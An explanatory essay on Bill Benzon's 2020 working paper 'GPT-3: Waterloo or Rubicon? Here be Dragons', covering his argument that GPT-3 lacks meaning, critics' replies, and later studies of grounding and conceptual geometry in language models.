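# Bill Benzon's 2020 working paper "GPT-3: Waterloo or Rubicon? Here be Dragons"

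## How the working paper came about and what its title means

*GPT-3: Waterloo or Rubicon? Here be Dragons* is a working paper that William (Bill) Benzon, a literary scholar with training in computational linguistics, published in August 2020. It is about GPT-3, a language model (a system trained on text to predict the next word or word-piece) from OpenAI. Benzon argues that GPT-3 has no access to meaning, but that it still works because text preserves traces of the geometry of the minds and the world that produced it. He also warns that a field that does not study language and mind may stall, even if its latest machine is impressive.

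OpenAI had described GPT-3 less than three months earlier. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported a model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. That was ten times as many as any earlier model of its general type. GPT-3 was trained only to predict what comes next in a text, but it could also do a surprising number of other tasks. A user who wanted a translation could type a few English sentences with their French versions, then one more English sentence, and GPT-3 would continue the pattern in French. It needed no retraining for the new task, since the examples, typically 10 to 100 of them, were part of the text it was continuing. Given examples this way, it got 71.2% on a test of trivia questions, matching the best systems that had been trained specifically for that test and, like GPT-3, could not look anything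 up. It wrote news articles that people had trouble telling from human ones. It did worse on some reading tests and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

In *The machine in my mind, my mind on the machine* (2022), a retrospective on his blog New Savanna, Benzon recalls starting a doctorate in English at the State University of New York at Buffalo in 1973. A year later he was studying computational semantics, the modelling of meaning in a form a computer can use, with the linguist David Hays, who had worked on machine translation at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s. Benzon built a network model of the concepts in one Shakespeare sonnet. In 1976 he and Hays sketched a system called Prospero, whose semantics would be rich enough to read all of Shakespeare. Hays declined to say when anyone might build it. Benzon privately expected it within about twenty years, but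 it was never built, and by the time he wrote about GPT-3, the technology he favoured had lost out.

### Two ways of handling meaning

The working paper uses three terms from semiotics, the study of signs. For the word "boat", the signifier is the word's form, the four letters on the page. The signified is the concept in somebody's mind of a thing that floats, carries people and can overturn. The referent is whatever the speaker is talking about in the world, such as the blue boat at the end of the pier. Benzon argues that GPT-3 has signifiers but neither signifieds nor referents.

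Benzon sets two traditions side by side. The first, distributional semantics, represents a word's meaning by the words that appear near it in large bodies of text. Benzon traces it to a 1949 memorandum by Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation. Weaver (1949), in *Translation*, imagines reading a book through a mask with a slit one word wide. A reader who sees only the word "fast" can't tell whether it means rapid or motionless. If the slit is widened to show N words on either side, and N is large enough, the reader can tell. Weaver thought the necessary size of N was something to measure, and that it might be zero for an article on a known mathematical subject and larger for sociology. He also saw that no machine could store every string of 2N + 1 words. Even with a vocabulary of only 2,000 words and N = 2, there are 2,000⁵, or 32 quadrillion, such strings, so a machine would need a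 way to use context that required less storage.

This ancestry slightly simplifies Weaver's memorandum. The slit is the first of its four approaches, and Weaver thought the last, translating through the features that all languages share, was the most promising. But he also says that one of his chief purposes is to urge statistical studies of meaning, so Benzon is not reading the idea into the memorandum.

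Gerard Salton, who worked on document retrieval in the 1960s and 1970s, made it practical. As Benzon explains in New Savanna's *No meaning, no how* (2020), Salton represented each document as a vector, a list of numbers standing for its words. He turned the user's query into a vector too, and retrieved the documents most similar to it. Suppose the whole vocabulary is "boat", "water" and "tax". A report of a drowning that uses these words 4, 6 and 0 times becomes (4, 6, 0). A budget report might be (0, 1, 7), and the query "boat water" is (1, 1, 0). One simple measure of similarity multiplies the query by each document, entry by entry, and adds up the results. The drowning report scores 10 and the budget report scores 1, so the procedure ranks the right document first without representing what a boat is.

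In symbolic AI, which dominated the field until the mid-1980s, people instead wrote down the concepts as rules and labelled networks. Benzon's example comes from Brian Phillips, another of Hays's students, whose program was meant to tell whether stories about people drowning were tragic. Phillips drew a network for "capsize" by hand. One node stands for a scene with two sub-scenes. In the first, a boat contains Horatio Smith, and in the second, the boat overturns. Smaller nodes stand for the individual objects and events.

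Phillips (1979), in *A Model for Knowledge and Its Application to Discourse Analysis*, describes the system behind such diagrams, in which five kinds of link join the nodes. Some are taxonomic (a bird is a kind of vertebrate), some connect whole propositions (Mary slapped John *because* he chased her), and one connects a concept to the little story that defines it, which is also represented as a network. The English labels in the diagrams are for the reader. Inside the program, a node has only a pointer to a separate dictionary of names. In Benzon's terms this is a network of signifieds, and a person had to enter every one.

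GPT-3 comes from the distributional line of research, though it draws at least as much on artificial neural networks as on Salton's vectors. Benzon puts its training text at 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Nobody wrote a grammar or a theory of meaning into it, and if training produced one, researchers could not recognise it.

### From a blog comment to a working paper

On 19 July 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen posted a reader's email on his blog, Marginal Revolution, under the title *GPT-3, etc* (2020), and said he had no real opinion of his own yet. The email described how players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game running on GPT-3, had got the game to write code, tutor them in pharmacology and translate between English, French and Chinese. The reader had expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine able to solve problems of any kind, in 20 to 50 years,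 but could now imagine textbooks dating its first appearance to 2020 or 2021.

Benzon wrote in a long comment that GPT-3 might be a game changer, but that getting there would take a lot of rethinking and at the moment "we're doing it wrong". Most of the comment imagined a future in which every child grows up with a computer of its own, as if with a pet. It ended with the line about dragons. In *Rambling in lockdown* (2020), posted on New Savanna the same day, he says he had played with GPT-3 "ever so little", and in May 2021 he was still putting questions to it through a friend who had access.

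Benzon meant to expand the comment into three or four blog posts. In the first, on New Savanna, he calls the series a set of priors "subject to correction by later events" and predicts that he will be wrong in many particulars. He believes in committing to the strongest position he can, because he learns most from being wrong about a position he held firmly. *No meaning, no how* followed on 27 July, a post on the brain and the mind on 29 July, and New Savanna's *A model and its reflection* (2020) on 31 July.

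By then the posts had outgrown a single document. Benzon kept GPT-3 and the nature of AI for one working paper and put off the speculation about the future to a second. Version 1 of the first came out on 5 August. A week later, in New Savanna's *Reflections on and current status of my GPT-3 project* (2020), the one planned sequel had become three, and he admitted to a couple of days of not knowing whether he was coming or going. Version 2 followed on 20 August. It has a separate chapter on the dimensionality of mind and world. The rest of the paper, as New Savanna sets it out, consists of a short preview and five chapters:

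- *Computers are strange beasts*: computers fit none of the old categories, so people form strange views of them.
- *No meaning, no how*: GPT-3 lacks understanding, and common sense eludes it as it eluded symbolic AI.
- *The brain, the mind, and GPT-3*: training works back from strings of signifiers to paths through a mental space of signifieds, which Benzon describes with the help of Peter Gärdenfors's geometric theory of concepts.
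- *Gestalt switch*: minds wrote the texts, so a model of the texts is also a model of the mind, if a very limited one.
- *Engineered intelligence at liberty in the world*: GPT-3 only reacts, and to do more such systems need mental models of the kind symbolic AI investigated.

### Rubicon, Waterloo, dragons

Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon, a small river in northern Italy, in 49 BC, starting a civil war he could not call off. Napoleon lost his last battle at Waterloo in 1815. In the New Savanna post of 27 July, Benzon answers that GPT-3 is both, so the "or" in the title is misleading. GPT-3 is a Rubicon because it is a real achievement and nobody can go back to the time before it. It is a *potential* Waterloo, a battle the field cannot win, because success tempts people to keep building the same kind of machine without understanding it, working faster and faster without making progress.

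In the preface on New Savanna, Benzon describes the same worry as a cartoon scene in which a research community walks triumphantly off a cliff and finds itself "standing proudly in mid-air". He believes researchers can avoid this by thinking about the nature of language and mind, so that they can find out what the engine is doing and gain control over it.

Benzon says two earlier communities failed in the same way. The first was machine translation, which collapsed in the mid-1960s. He argues that it had promised too much and delivered too little, so the prospect of practical results no longer justified federal money, and the government would not pay for pure research into language. In his 2022 retrospective, he is more forgiving about the promises because the researchers were young, the field was new, and they wanted funding. Hays drew his lessons from living through the collapse, while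 Benzon admits he could only hear about them.

Symbolic AI collapsed next, in the mid-1980s, and this time Benzon had a stake in the outcome. He gives three reasons for the collapse. People had to code the models by hand, which took time. Running them took a lot of computing power. And common-sense reasoning turned out to have no end, so the models kept growing. Everyone knows that a man in an overturned boat gets wet, that wet clothes are heavy, and that heavy clothes make it harder to swim. A hand-built network has to contain every such fact or a way to derive it.

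This history is reasonable, but it doesn't fully support the warning. Benzon complains that nothing he has read shows that the people behind GPT-3 are interested in the nature of language or mind. But the symbolic researchers were interested in little else, and by his own account some of the machine translation groups were writing grammars meant to capture the ones in people's heads. Both enterprises collapsed anyway. The two cases show that a confident field can run out of money or reach a limit that its early successes had hidden. They don't show that neglecting the theory of language makes a field reach that limit sooner, and Benzon needs other arguments for that.

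The dragons in the title come from the phrase people associate with the blank edges of old maps. Benzon uses them to mark territory where the available concepts stop working. In his post of 19 July, he calls artificial minds the dragons of the 21st century, "betwixt and between" the existing categories. The following spring, in New Savanna's *Thoughts about recent work, where it's going* (2021), he grants that GPT-3 does not understand a Jerry Seinfeld joke as a person does, but he still can't find a word for what it does with the joke, and he rejects "process" as a cop-out.

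Benzon gave his clearest explanation in New Savanna's *GPT-3 has rendered Alan Turing 1950 obsolete* (2023). He argues that a language model is unintelligible relative to a system of thought, and that unintelligibility is not a property of the model like its number of layers. Aristotle could not have understood an internal combustion engine, but the reason lies in his system of thought rather than in the engine. Others reacted similarly to GPT-3. In *Non-Human Words*, Rees (2022) argues that such models unsettle the modern idea that only humans have reason and language.

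The dragons in the title go back to a comparison in *The Evolution of Cognition*, an article Benzon and Hays published in 1990. Benzon quotes it at length in the New Savanna post that opened the series. The steam locomotive was plainly a mechanism, yet it moved by itself, which until then only animals and people had done, so it was unclear whether it was animate. People called it an iron horse. Benzon and Hays suggest that people came to accept it once they could think of moving by oneself and deciding for oneself as separate things, since an iron horse is frightening only if it might choose to leave the rails and charge. The computer is ambiguous in the same way. It is inanimate, but people deal with it through language, which they had previously used only with each other, so they slip into treating it as a person. By analogy, people lack a settled way of thinking in which handling language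 does not imply having a mind.

Benzon uses the comparison to dismiss runaway superintelligence, the idea that an AGI will rapidly improve itself until it far outstrips human beings. In his original comment, he called this idea "bullshit", in a bracket just after writing "We're IN the Singularity". The Singularity usually means such a runaway, but Benzon seems to mean only that there is no turning back. In the blog series, he more politely calls the idea a fantasy that arises because computers are still strange to us. When he reprinted the comment after the release of ChatGPT, in *Thoughts on the implications of GPT-3, two years ago and now*, he stood by it.

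The dismissal is less well supported than its tone suggests. People's tendency to project their fears onto machines they do not understand may explain why the belief is popular, but not whether it is true. The comparison with the locomotive adds little support, because anyone could establish that a locomotive never decides to leave the rails, while what a future computer might decide is the point in dispute. The 1990 article also includes a prediction that counts against the dismissal, that people will sooner or later build a technology able to do what only they could do before. Writing on New Savanna in 2022, Benzon guessed that Hays had written that paragraph and had meant specialised tasks, which the computer would take over one at a time.

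## Why Benzon held that GPT-3 has no access to meaning

Benzon's argument begins with GPT-3's training data, which contain only the spellings of words, the bare signifiers. In the New Savanna post *No meaning, no how*, he writes that a word also has a pronunciation, one or more meanings, a grammatical use and connotations.

People wrote the strings GPT-3 was trained on while dealing with the world. Each writer had a mental model of the world, based on perception. Benzon takes this model to have many dimensions, and syntax lets the writer turn it into a one-dimensional string that someone else can take in. GPT-3 gets only the string. The order in the string comes from minds and the world, which Benzon says have become entangled in it, but the string contains neither. He concludes that GPT-3 has no meaning to work with and that readers supply any meaning they see in its output. They do this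 without noticing, because the habit serves them well with text from other people.

Readers do have this habit. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) illustrates it with Noam Chomsky's grammatical sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which seems to be nonsense but which people can make sense of if they try. But people understand a correct answer to a trivia question without trying, so the habit can't be the whole reason GPT-3's output reads as meaningful.

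Benzon concedes that without the coupling between the strings and the world, the training data would collapse into an unordered pile and GPT-3 would have nothing to learn from. He calls his critique "unassailable" because it argues from first principles, but he says the success of such systems is equally unassailable. He therefore has to explain that success, and the explanation takes up much of the rest of the working paper.

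Benzon cites in support Martin Kay, a computational linguist who had worked with Hays. In a speech accepting a lifetime achievement award, published in 2005, Kay said that grammatical analysis often leaves a sentence with many possible readings. "She saw the man with the telescope" has two, because the grammar doesn't settle who has the telescope. Kay said the remaining questions are about the world, such as what it would be reasonable to say or believe in the situation. Nobody had a computer model of all that, so researchers used statistics about neighbouring words as a substitute. Kay called this an "ignorance model". He wished the enterprise well and accepted it as a stopgap, but he expected very little of it.

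Benzon says that Kay's complaint is more or less his own point about GPT-3, but the two claims differ. Kay complained about a substitute that does its job badly, so a better substitute would resolve his complaint. He also had in mind words that occur very close together, whereas GPT-3 can take account of whole pages. Benzon claims that no statistics over signifiers amount to meaning, however well they do the job. GPT-3's success is therefore evidence against Kay's low expectations but not against Benzon's claim.

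### Lacker's nonsense questions

Benzon also offers some evidence from GPT-3's behaviour, taken from a test that the software engineer Kevin Lacker described in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (July 2020). Lacker began with a prompt that OpenAI suggested, five factual questions with correct answers, and then added his own questions. GPT-3 did well on ordinary ones, answering that a giraffe has two eyes and that a dog might be in a bad mood because it is hungry or hot. Lacker guessed that it had read such facts somewhere, so he tried comparisons too dull for anyone to have written down. It got four out of five right, but said a pencil is heavier than a toaster. Then he asked nonsense questions. GPT-3 answered that his foot has two eyes, that the sun and a blade of grass have one each, and that you sporgle a morgle by using a sporgle.

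Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied on Twitter that everything depends on the text before the conversation. He added an instruction to answer normal questions and reply "yo be real" to nonsense, along with two examples of nonsense. Arram Sabeti (2020), in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, tested the idea with more examples. GPT-3 now rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions, including how many eyes a foot has, and still answered that a spider has eight eyes. It accepted 29 of 36 sensible questions. Five of the seven it wrongly rejected were unanswerable, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Caesar.

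This greatly weakens Lacker's evidence. His prompt contained only sensible questions with confident answers, so a system that continues text would be expected to keep answering confidently. GPT-3's answer that a foot has two eyes therefore doesn't show that it couldn't tell sense from nonsense. Lacker warns in his post that a different prompt can change the results drastically, but Benzon quotes the questions on New Savanna without that warning.

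But the repair was far from perfect. One of Sabeti's examples of nonsense asked where rocks learn to play piano, and GPT-3 also rejected a question asking where people learn to play piano. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating the usual from the unusual rather than sense from nonsense. When he tried a version of the prompt that also allowed "I don't know", GPT-3 did better than chance, but it dismissed as nonsense a meaningful question about whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. It answered "I don't know" when asked whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's license.

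Sabeti's results include some errors that would have supported Benzon's argument better than the foot example. GPT-3 answered that a human can ride a mouse and that a bulldozer can fit inside a breadbox. Both questions are sensible, and anyone with a rough idea of the sizes involved can answer them.

### An artificial brain in a vat

Benzon thinks such questions are easy for people because much of our basic knowledge of the physical world rests on analogue or nearly analogue representations. An analogue representation varies continuously with the thing it stands for, as the mercury in a thermometer rises with the temperature. A person who can recall the rough sizes of a bulldozer and a breadbox can say which is bigger without having read a sentence comparing them. Benzon thinks neither symbolic AI nor GPT-3 has this ability. If he is right, people don't store most common-sense facts as a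 list, which would also help explain why symbolic AI never finished listing them.

In *No meaning, no how*, Benzon says he won't argue for this theory and refers readers to William Powers's 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, whose model Hays had built into his own. But the theory leads him to ask how a system could form such representations without direct access to the world. He notes that GPT-3's makers listed its lack of video and physical interaction among its limitations, and he wonders whether only robots will develop robust common sense.

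In the working paper's chapter summaries, Benzon describes GPT-3 as an artificial brain in a vat. The phrase comes from a philosophical thought experiment about a brain that lives in a tank and receives artificial signals that convincingly imitate sight and touch. GPT-3 lacks even this imitation of the senses. In the abstract, Benzon says that artificial systems have inherent limits because they lack a sensorimotor system that evolved over millions of years.

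Emily Bender and Alexander Koller similarly argued in 2020 that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. Their best-known illustration is an octopus that eavesdrops on two people until it can use their words correctly. As Piantadosi and Hill (2022) recount it in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, the octopus cannot pick out which object is a coconut. It knows which words go with "coconut", but not what any of them refer to.

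Unlike Benzon's version, Bender and Koller's octopus example includes a task on which missing meaning makes a difference. Benzon argues from what the training data contain, so no test result could prove him wrong. On his argument, GPT-3 would have no meaning even if it had passed everything Lacker asked. Still, he takes the success of language models more seriously than some of their critics do. He called it a big mistake to dismiss them as "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a later paper that Bender co-wrote.

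### Readers from another world

Benzon restated his argument in March 2023 in *The issue of meaning in large language models (LLMs)*, which he posted on New Savanna and on the discussion forum LessWrong. He imagines replacing every word in every text with a dot of its own colour and training a model on the strings of dots. The model would work just like a language model, except that users would have to prompt it with dots. Benzon sees no meaning in this model, yet people could read its output once the dots were changed back into words. He adds that if texts contained meaning, we could all read foreign languages.

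A commenter who posts as gjm thought this was "utterly false". gjm imagined people much like us on another world who share no language with us, know nothing of our planet, and receive everything ever written in English, without pictures. gjm bet that they would eventually work out most of the language and a great deal about our world. gjm added that a text in a foreign language can have a meaning even if a particular reader doesn't know how to get at it.

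Benzon asked how these people could ever identify the word for apple, and gjm outlined a way. They would learn the numerals from page numbers, and arithmetic from lists of primes and simple equations. Mathematical prose mixes formulas with ordinary words, so they could work out the words for "number" and "even". They would identify "planet", "star" and "year" from physics formulas, and "light" from Maxwell's equations, which would help them work out the names of colours. Each new word would make the next one easier to identify. They might still be unable to work out some things, such as which side is left and which is right.

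Benzon called this hand-waving, and it is, but the sketch is plausible. It weakens the coloured-dots argument, since English would be only coloured dots to these readers at first. If they could learn about our world from it, then the patterns carry information about the world even with no English speaker present to supply it. The sketch doesn't show that GPT-3 can do the same. gjm's readers have bodies and have seen stars and light of their own, so they would be matching our words to concepts they already had.

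gjm's other example gets around this difficulty. Most people who know that the Higgs boson is heavier than the proton know it only from words. Physicists at CERN did the experiments and wrote down the results, other people passed them on, and the news reached gjm. It reached the training data of language models in the same way. In both cases the contact with the world happened at CERN, and everything afterwards was words. gjm asked why the sentence should have meaning when a person produces it and none when a model does.

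Benzon's answer was to divide meaning into parts. He first separates intention from what he calls semanticity. "That's a bright idea" has the same semanticity whether the speaker is sincere or sarcastic, but the intention differs. Semanticity then has two components:

- **Relationality** consists of the relations among words. Pines and oaks are kinds of tree, and trees grow, die and burn.
- **Adhesion** links a concept to the world. For salt, the link is mainly its taste. NaCl gets its link through chemical theory, and an abstract concept such as charity gets one through a pattern that many different stories can fit, in which someone does something nice for someone else without thought of reward.

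Benzon says that language models rely on relationality alone. The coloured dots remove adhesion but keep relationality, so a model of the dots would work. He says he had already discussed these components in an appendix to the working paper, though the August 2020 table of contents lists no appendix.

This answer explains well how other-world readers could make any progress, but it conflicts with Benzon's 2020 claim that nobody could get "a scintilla of meaning" out of the signifiers. If relations among words are a component of meaning, and a model captures them, then it has captured more than a scintilla. He came close to accepting this in *Understanding LLMs*, where he called what the models work with "relational meaning" but denied that it is fully equivalent to meaning in the ordinary sense.

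The division separates people from models less clearly in the case of the Higgs boson, because gjm's knowledge of it is as relational as a model's. gjm asked again what the difference was, and Benzon replied that it was more than he could deal with at the moment. Elsewhere in the thread he had suggested an answer by saying that many words get their semanticity mainly from adhesion to the physical world, and that without those words the whole structure of language is cut off from the world. A person who reads that the Higgs boson is heavy has lifted heavy things, while a language model has no experience of that kind to support any of its words. This difference is real, but it concerns their whole vocabularies and doesn't show that the model's sentence about the Higgs boson is meaningless.

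Piantadosi and Hill would say that Benzon wrongly puts reference ahead of conceptual role, which is how a concept relates to other concepts. In their view, a concept's meaning lies mostly in that role. A postage stamp could be made of glass or exist only online, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Something is a stamp roughly because you pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. People understand "justice" and "aphid-sized accordion", even though the first has no object to point at and the second doesn't exist. Reference is one optional part of a concept's role, so the octopus that can't find the coconut lacks only that part of the meaning.

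It follows that looking at a system's training data, as Benzon does, cannot settle what the system means. Measurements of the moon's position contain no theory of gravity, but people can work one out from them because gravity produced those positions. Similarly, Piantadosi and Hill argue, human concepts produced the text, and a model might recover some of their structure from it. To settle what the model means, one has to look at how its internal states relate to each other. Piantadosi and Hill think the evidence so far is a "promising, partial affirmative".

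Their argument is stronger on this point. Benzon's premises are true, but they show that GPT-3 has no meaning at all only if meaning requires adhesion. When their paper came up in the thread, Benzon had read only the abstract and didn't think it counted strongly against his view. His "relationality" is close to their "conceptual role", and much of the remaining disagreement is about which components to call "meaning".

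### What text leaves out

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) proposes looking for measurable differences between concepts learned from text alone and concepts connected to perception, which would make the dispute less about words. If there are no such differences, there is little reason to say that the connection to perception matters.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, looked for such differences across about 4,442 words. They started from two sets of ratings, one by 829 people and one by 3,500. Seven of the rating scales cover qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a word is. Six measure how much people experience the thing through a given sense, such as smell, and five cover actions with a given part of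 the body. The researchers gave the same instructions to four models, four times each. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also trained on images.

People don't agree perfectly with each other, so Xu and colleagues tested whether four models agreed with individual people at least as closely as people agreed with each other. The models did so in 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven general scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales, and 2 of 20 on the movement scales. All six successes on the sensory and movement scales came from GPT-4, while the two text-only models had none in 22 comparisons.

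That is roughly the pattern Benzon's account predicts, but the text-only models' ratings for the senses still partly matched people's. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reports how closely each model's ratings followed the human averages, where 1 means the same ranking of words and 0 means no relation. GPT-3.5 scored above 0.90 for pleasantness, 0.38 for actions with the foot or leg, and 0.27 for vision. So adhesion, or at least knowledge about it, seems to come in degrees, as gjm had suggested. In a commentary on the study, *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) similarly argue that if language already encodes rich sensory information, the boundary between what people learn from words and what they learn from their senses blurs.

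Ratings are also an indirect measure. A model could correctly rate how strongly people experience a flower through smell without smelling anything, because the rating tests its information about people's experience. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, trained models further on human ratings, which brought them closer to people. The improvement carried over to other languages and related senses, but not to a task with a different design. Models without sense organs can therefore gain some of what they lack from the ratings of people who have them. However, the lack of improvement on the other task suggests that the models had partly learned how to do ratings.

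*The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of a concept, using 21 newer models, including some of the most capable available. For abstract concepts, people draw on bodily, emotional and social experience, and the models still differed from them by a large and consistent margin. But the study also found features inside Google's Gemma models that relate to these kinds of experience, so the models seem to have some of the structure without using it as people do.

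Training on images narrows the gap most on scales related to vision, as one would expect. In the 2023 figures, GPT-4 scored 0.76 for vision against GPT-3.5's 0.27, and 0.91 against 0.26 for how easy a word is to imagine. For the foot and leg, the score rose only from 0.38 to 0.58. Xu and colleagues also found larger gains on scales that correlate with vision in the human ratings. This link to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways that OpenAI hasn't disclosed, so the images may not explain all of its gains.

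Benzon had already said in the 2023 thread that his argument was about language models, not every possible AI, and that systems with access to more than text have a contact with the physical world that language models lack. So his case against GPT-3 doesn't directly apply to models that also train on pictures. But a picture of a bulldozer doesn't show what it is like to push against one. GPT-4 was comparable to individual people on four of the six sensory scales but only two of the five movement scales, and Gemini, which had also trained on images, was comparable on none of the eleven.

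## How text can carry the geometry of meaning

If GPT-3 learned only from bare signifiers, Benzon has to explain why it works so well. He gave an explanation in a New Savanna post of 29 July 2020 and repeated its central paragraphs two days later in *Interlude* (2020). He wanted a framework that would make GPT-3's success unsurprising, and he built it mostly from other people's ideas. It does not describe GPT-3's inner workings.

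### From a mind to a string and back

Benzon started from a remark by the computer scientist Graham Neubig in an online discussion of Bender and Koller's argument that form alone can't teach meaning. Neubig agreed with them but thought they were a little harsh. He suggested that a model trained on form might learn something like an "isomorphic transform" onto meaning space, and that a small amount of grounding would then be enough. An isomorphism is a one-to-one matching that preserves connections, so two items are connected on one side exactly when their partners are connected on the other. For example, a metro map with the station names removed still shows which stations are next to which, and a traveller who can identify a few of them can work out many of the others. In this analogy, training on text would produce the map, and grounding would supply the first few names.

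This only makes sense if meaning has a structure that a map could share. Benzon draws on Sydney Lamb, a linguist from the first generation of machine translation researchers, who held that meaning lies in relations. A node's meaning, for Lamb, is its position in the whole network. The network's outer edges connect to the outside world through the senses and muscles, and to the body's interior through sensors that monitor the blood, lungs and joints, and through hormones and smooth muscle. Phillips labelled his nodes to help the reader, and he needed to because he wasn't building a robot, so nothing else connected his network to the world. A person's network needs no labels, and even the difference between a signifier and a signified is only a difference of position in it.

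Lamb's principle gives Benzon less support than he might want. It holds that meaning comes from relations in a network, but these include the relations that connect the network to perception and movement, and GPT-3 doesn't have those connections.

Next, Benzon assumes that each signified is a point in a mental space with many dimensions, so a list of numbers can give its position. The space is abstract, unlike the three-dimensional space that neurons occupy. In a single sentence, he moves from a network to a space without saying how a node gets its coordinates. Existing programs can assign coordinates by placing linked nodes close together.

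Writing then turns a path through the space into a one-dimensional string. Benzon had used a similar idea in 2018, when he proposed that a computer could "read" a novel by sliding a window along the text and plotting the window's path through a semantic space. In the 2020 paper he applies the idea to the writer, and says that the order of signifiers on the string and the distances between them depend on the distances and orientations of their signifieds in mental space.

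In Benzon's account, training reverses this process. GPT-3 uses the distances and order in an enormous number of strings to compute how the signifieds must be arranged. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) raise a similar possibility in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*. If meanings determine how people use words, they suggest, then building a model from usage is reverse engineering.

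### What counts of neighbouring words recover

Benzon's account of writing can't be right for a single sentence. In "the dog barked at the postman", "dog" is next to "barked" and "cat" doesn't appear, even though "dog" is no closer in meaning to "barked" than to "cat". Grammar also determines much of the word order. A Japanese writer with the same idea of dogs would put the verb last.

Benzon noticed that his formulation also ignored the distinction between semantic memory (general knowledge, such as that dogs bark) and episodic memory (particular events). He addressed this in an appendix he added to the post on 2 August, probably the one he recalled in 2023. A sentence about one dog and one postman describes an episode, and the general arrangement of concepts can only show up over a great many episodes.

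In a toy example, Grindrod and colleagues invent counts of how often three animal words occur near "paws", "bark" and "wing". "Dog" gets (50, 77, 3), "cat" gets (48, 4, 2) and "bird" gets (0, 10, 47). Cosine similarity, the usual way to compare such vectors, divides the sum of products used in the document retrieval example by the product of the vectors' lengths. For "dog" and "cat", the sum is 50 × 48 + 77 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 2,714. The lengths are about 91.9 and 48.2, so the similarity is 2,714 ÷ 4,428, or about 0.61. A value of 1 would mean the vectors point in the same direction.

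| Pair | Cosine similarity | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | 0.61 | 73 |
| dog, bird | 0.21 | 94 |
| cat, bird | 0.06 | 66 |

By cosine, "dog" and "cat" are the most similar pair because they occur with some of the same words, although the counts don't show that they ever occur together. Benzon's account therefore needs to be corrected to treat similar surroundings across many texts as the evidence for closeness in meaning. Closeness on the page matters only as a way of measuring those surroundings.

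The last column shows that, by straight-line distance, "cat" is closer to "bird" than to "dog". This is because "dog" has 130 occurrences in the table and "cat" only 54, so the vector for "dog" is much longer, and straight-line distance depends on length while cosine doesn't. A claim that text preserves the distances between concepts therefore needs to specify which distance it means.

GPT-3 learns its vectors by adjusting them until they help it predict text, rather than by building a table of counts. It then revises them in context through self-attention, which replaces each word's vector with a weighted sum of the vectors in the surrounding text and is repeated through many layers. "Bark" can therefore end up with one vector beside "dog" and another beside "tree". Grindrod and colleagues argue that this is still distributional semantics at its core, because the model starts from vectors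 that capture how words are distributed.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives the mathematics for simpler methods, which learn only from how often pairs of words occur together. These statistics form a square table, M\*, and its eigendecomposition, M\* = ΦΛ\*Φᵀ, splits it into independent patterns (the columns of Φ) with a strength for each (the entries of Λ\*). The patterns and their strengths determine the vectors the methods learn.

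Suppose that how often two month names occur together depends only on how many months apart they are, with December and January as neighbours. The table of these counts then has the same structure whichever month you start from, and its patterns are sine and cosine waves. If the slowest waves dominate, month number m has coordinates (cos 30m°, sin 30m°), so the twelve months form a circle even if no text states that the year is a cycle. The paper shows more generally that when the counts depend on a continuous variable, the learned vectors form similar curved shapes.

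This result is good evidence for the last step of Benzon's account because it shows how order in the world can become geometry in a model through word counts alone. The exact result doesn't cover GPT-3, which learns from whole passages.

Benzon also changes Neubig's term. He quotes "isomorphic" correctly, but a few paragraphs later he writes of "Neubig's isometric transform". An isometric transform preserves distances, so this is a stronger claim. A metro map is isomorphic to the railway but not isometric, because it may draw two stations an inch apart whether they are 400 metres or 4 kilometres from each other. Benzon shows no sign of noticing the change, but he describes both writing and training in terms of distances, so the stronger claim isn't just a slip.

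### Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces

Benzon turns to the Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors for an idea of what a mental space could be like. Chatterjee and Schockaert summarise Gärdenfors's theory in *Probing the Conceptual Space of ChatGPT and GPT-4*. A conceptual space has quality dimensions, such as size or hue, that group into domains. The domain of colour consists of hue, saturation and brightness. Hue runs in a circle, from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. An individual thing, such as a particular apple, is a point in the space, and a concept is a region. The region for raspberries therefore lies inside the region for berries, and the regions for apples and pears don't overlap.

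Gärdenfors proposes that natural concepts occupy convex regions, meaning that any point between two members is also a member. If two shades are both red, so is every shade between them. One way to get such regions is to give each concept a prototype, or most typical example, and assign every point to the nearest one. A point x then belongs to prototype p when |x − p| ≤ |x − q| for every other prototype q. With ordinary straight-line distance, the boundary between p and each q is flat and lies halfway between them. The region for p is convex because it contains only the points on p's side of all these flat boundaries. The theory may also explain why people can learn a concept from a few examples, since these may be enough to estimate the prototype.

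Benzon uses this to think about how the mind mirrors the world. Things differ in many respects, and a mind can keep track of them if it has dimensions for the respects that matter. He later called what makes this possible the "metaphysical structure" of the world, in *World, mind, and learnability*. Julian Michael, who had summarized the argument over Bender and Koller's paper, had already used colour as an example of grounding. Benzon thought Gärdenfors's theory could extend the example to other concepts.

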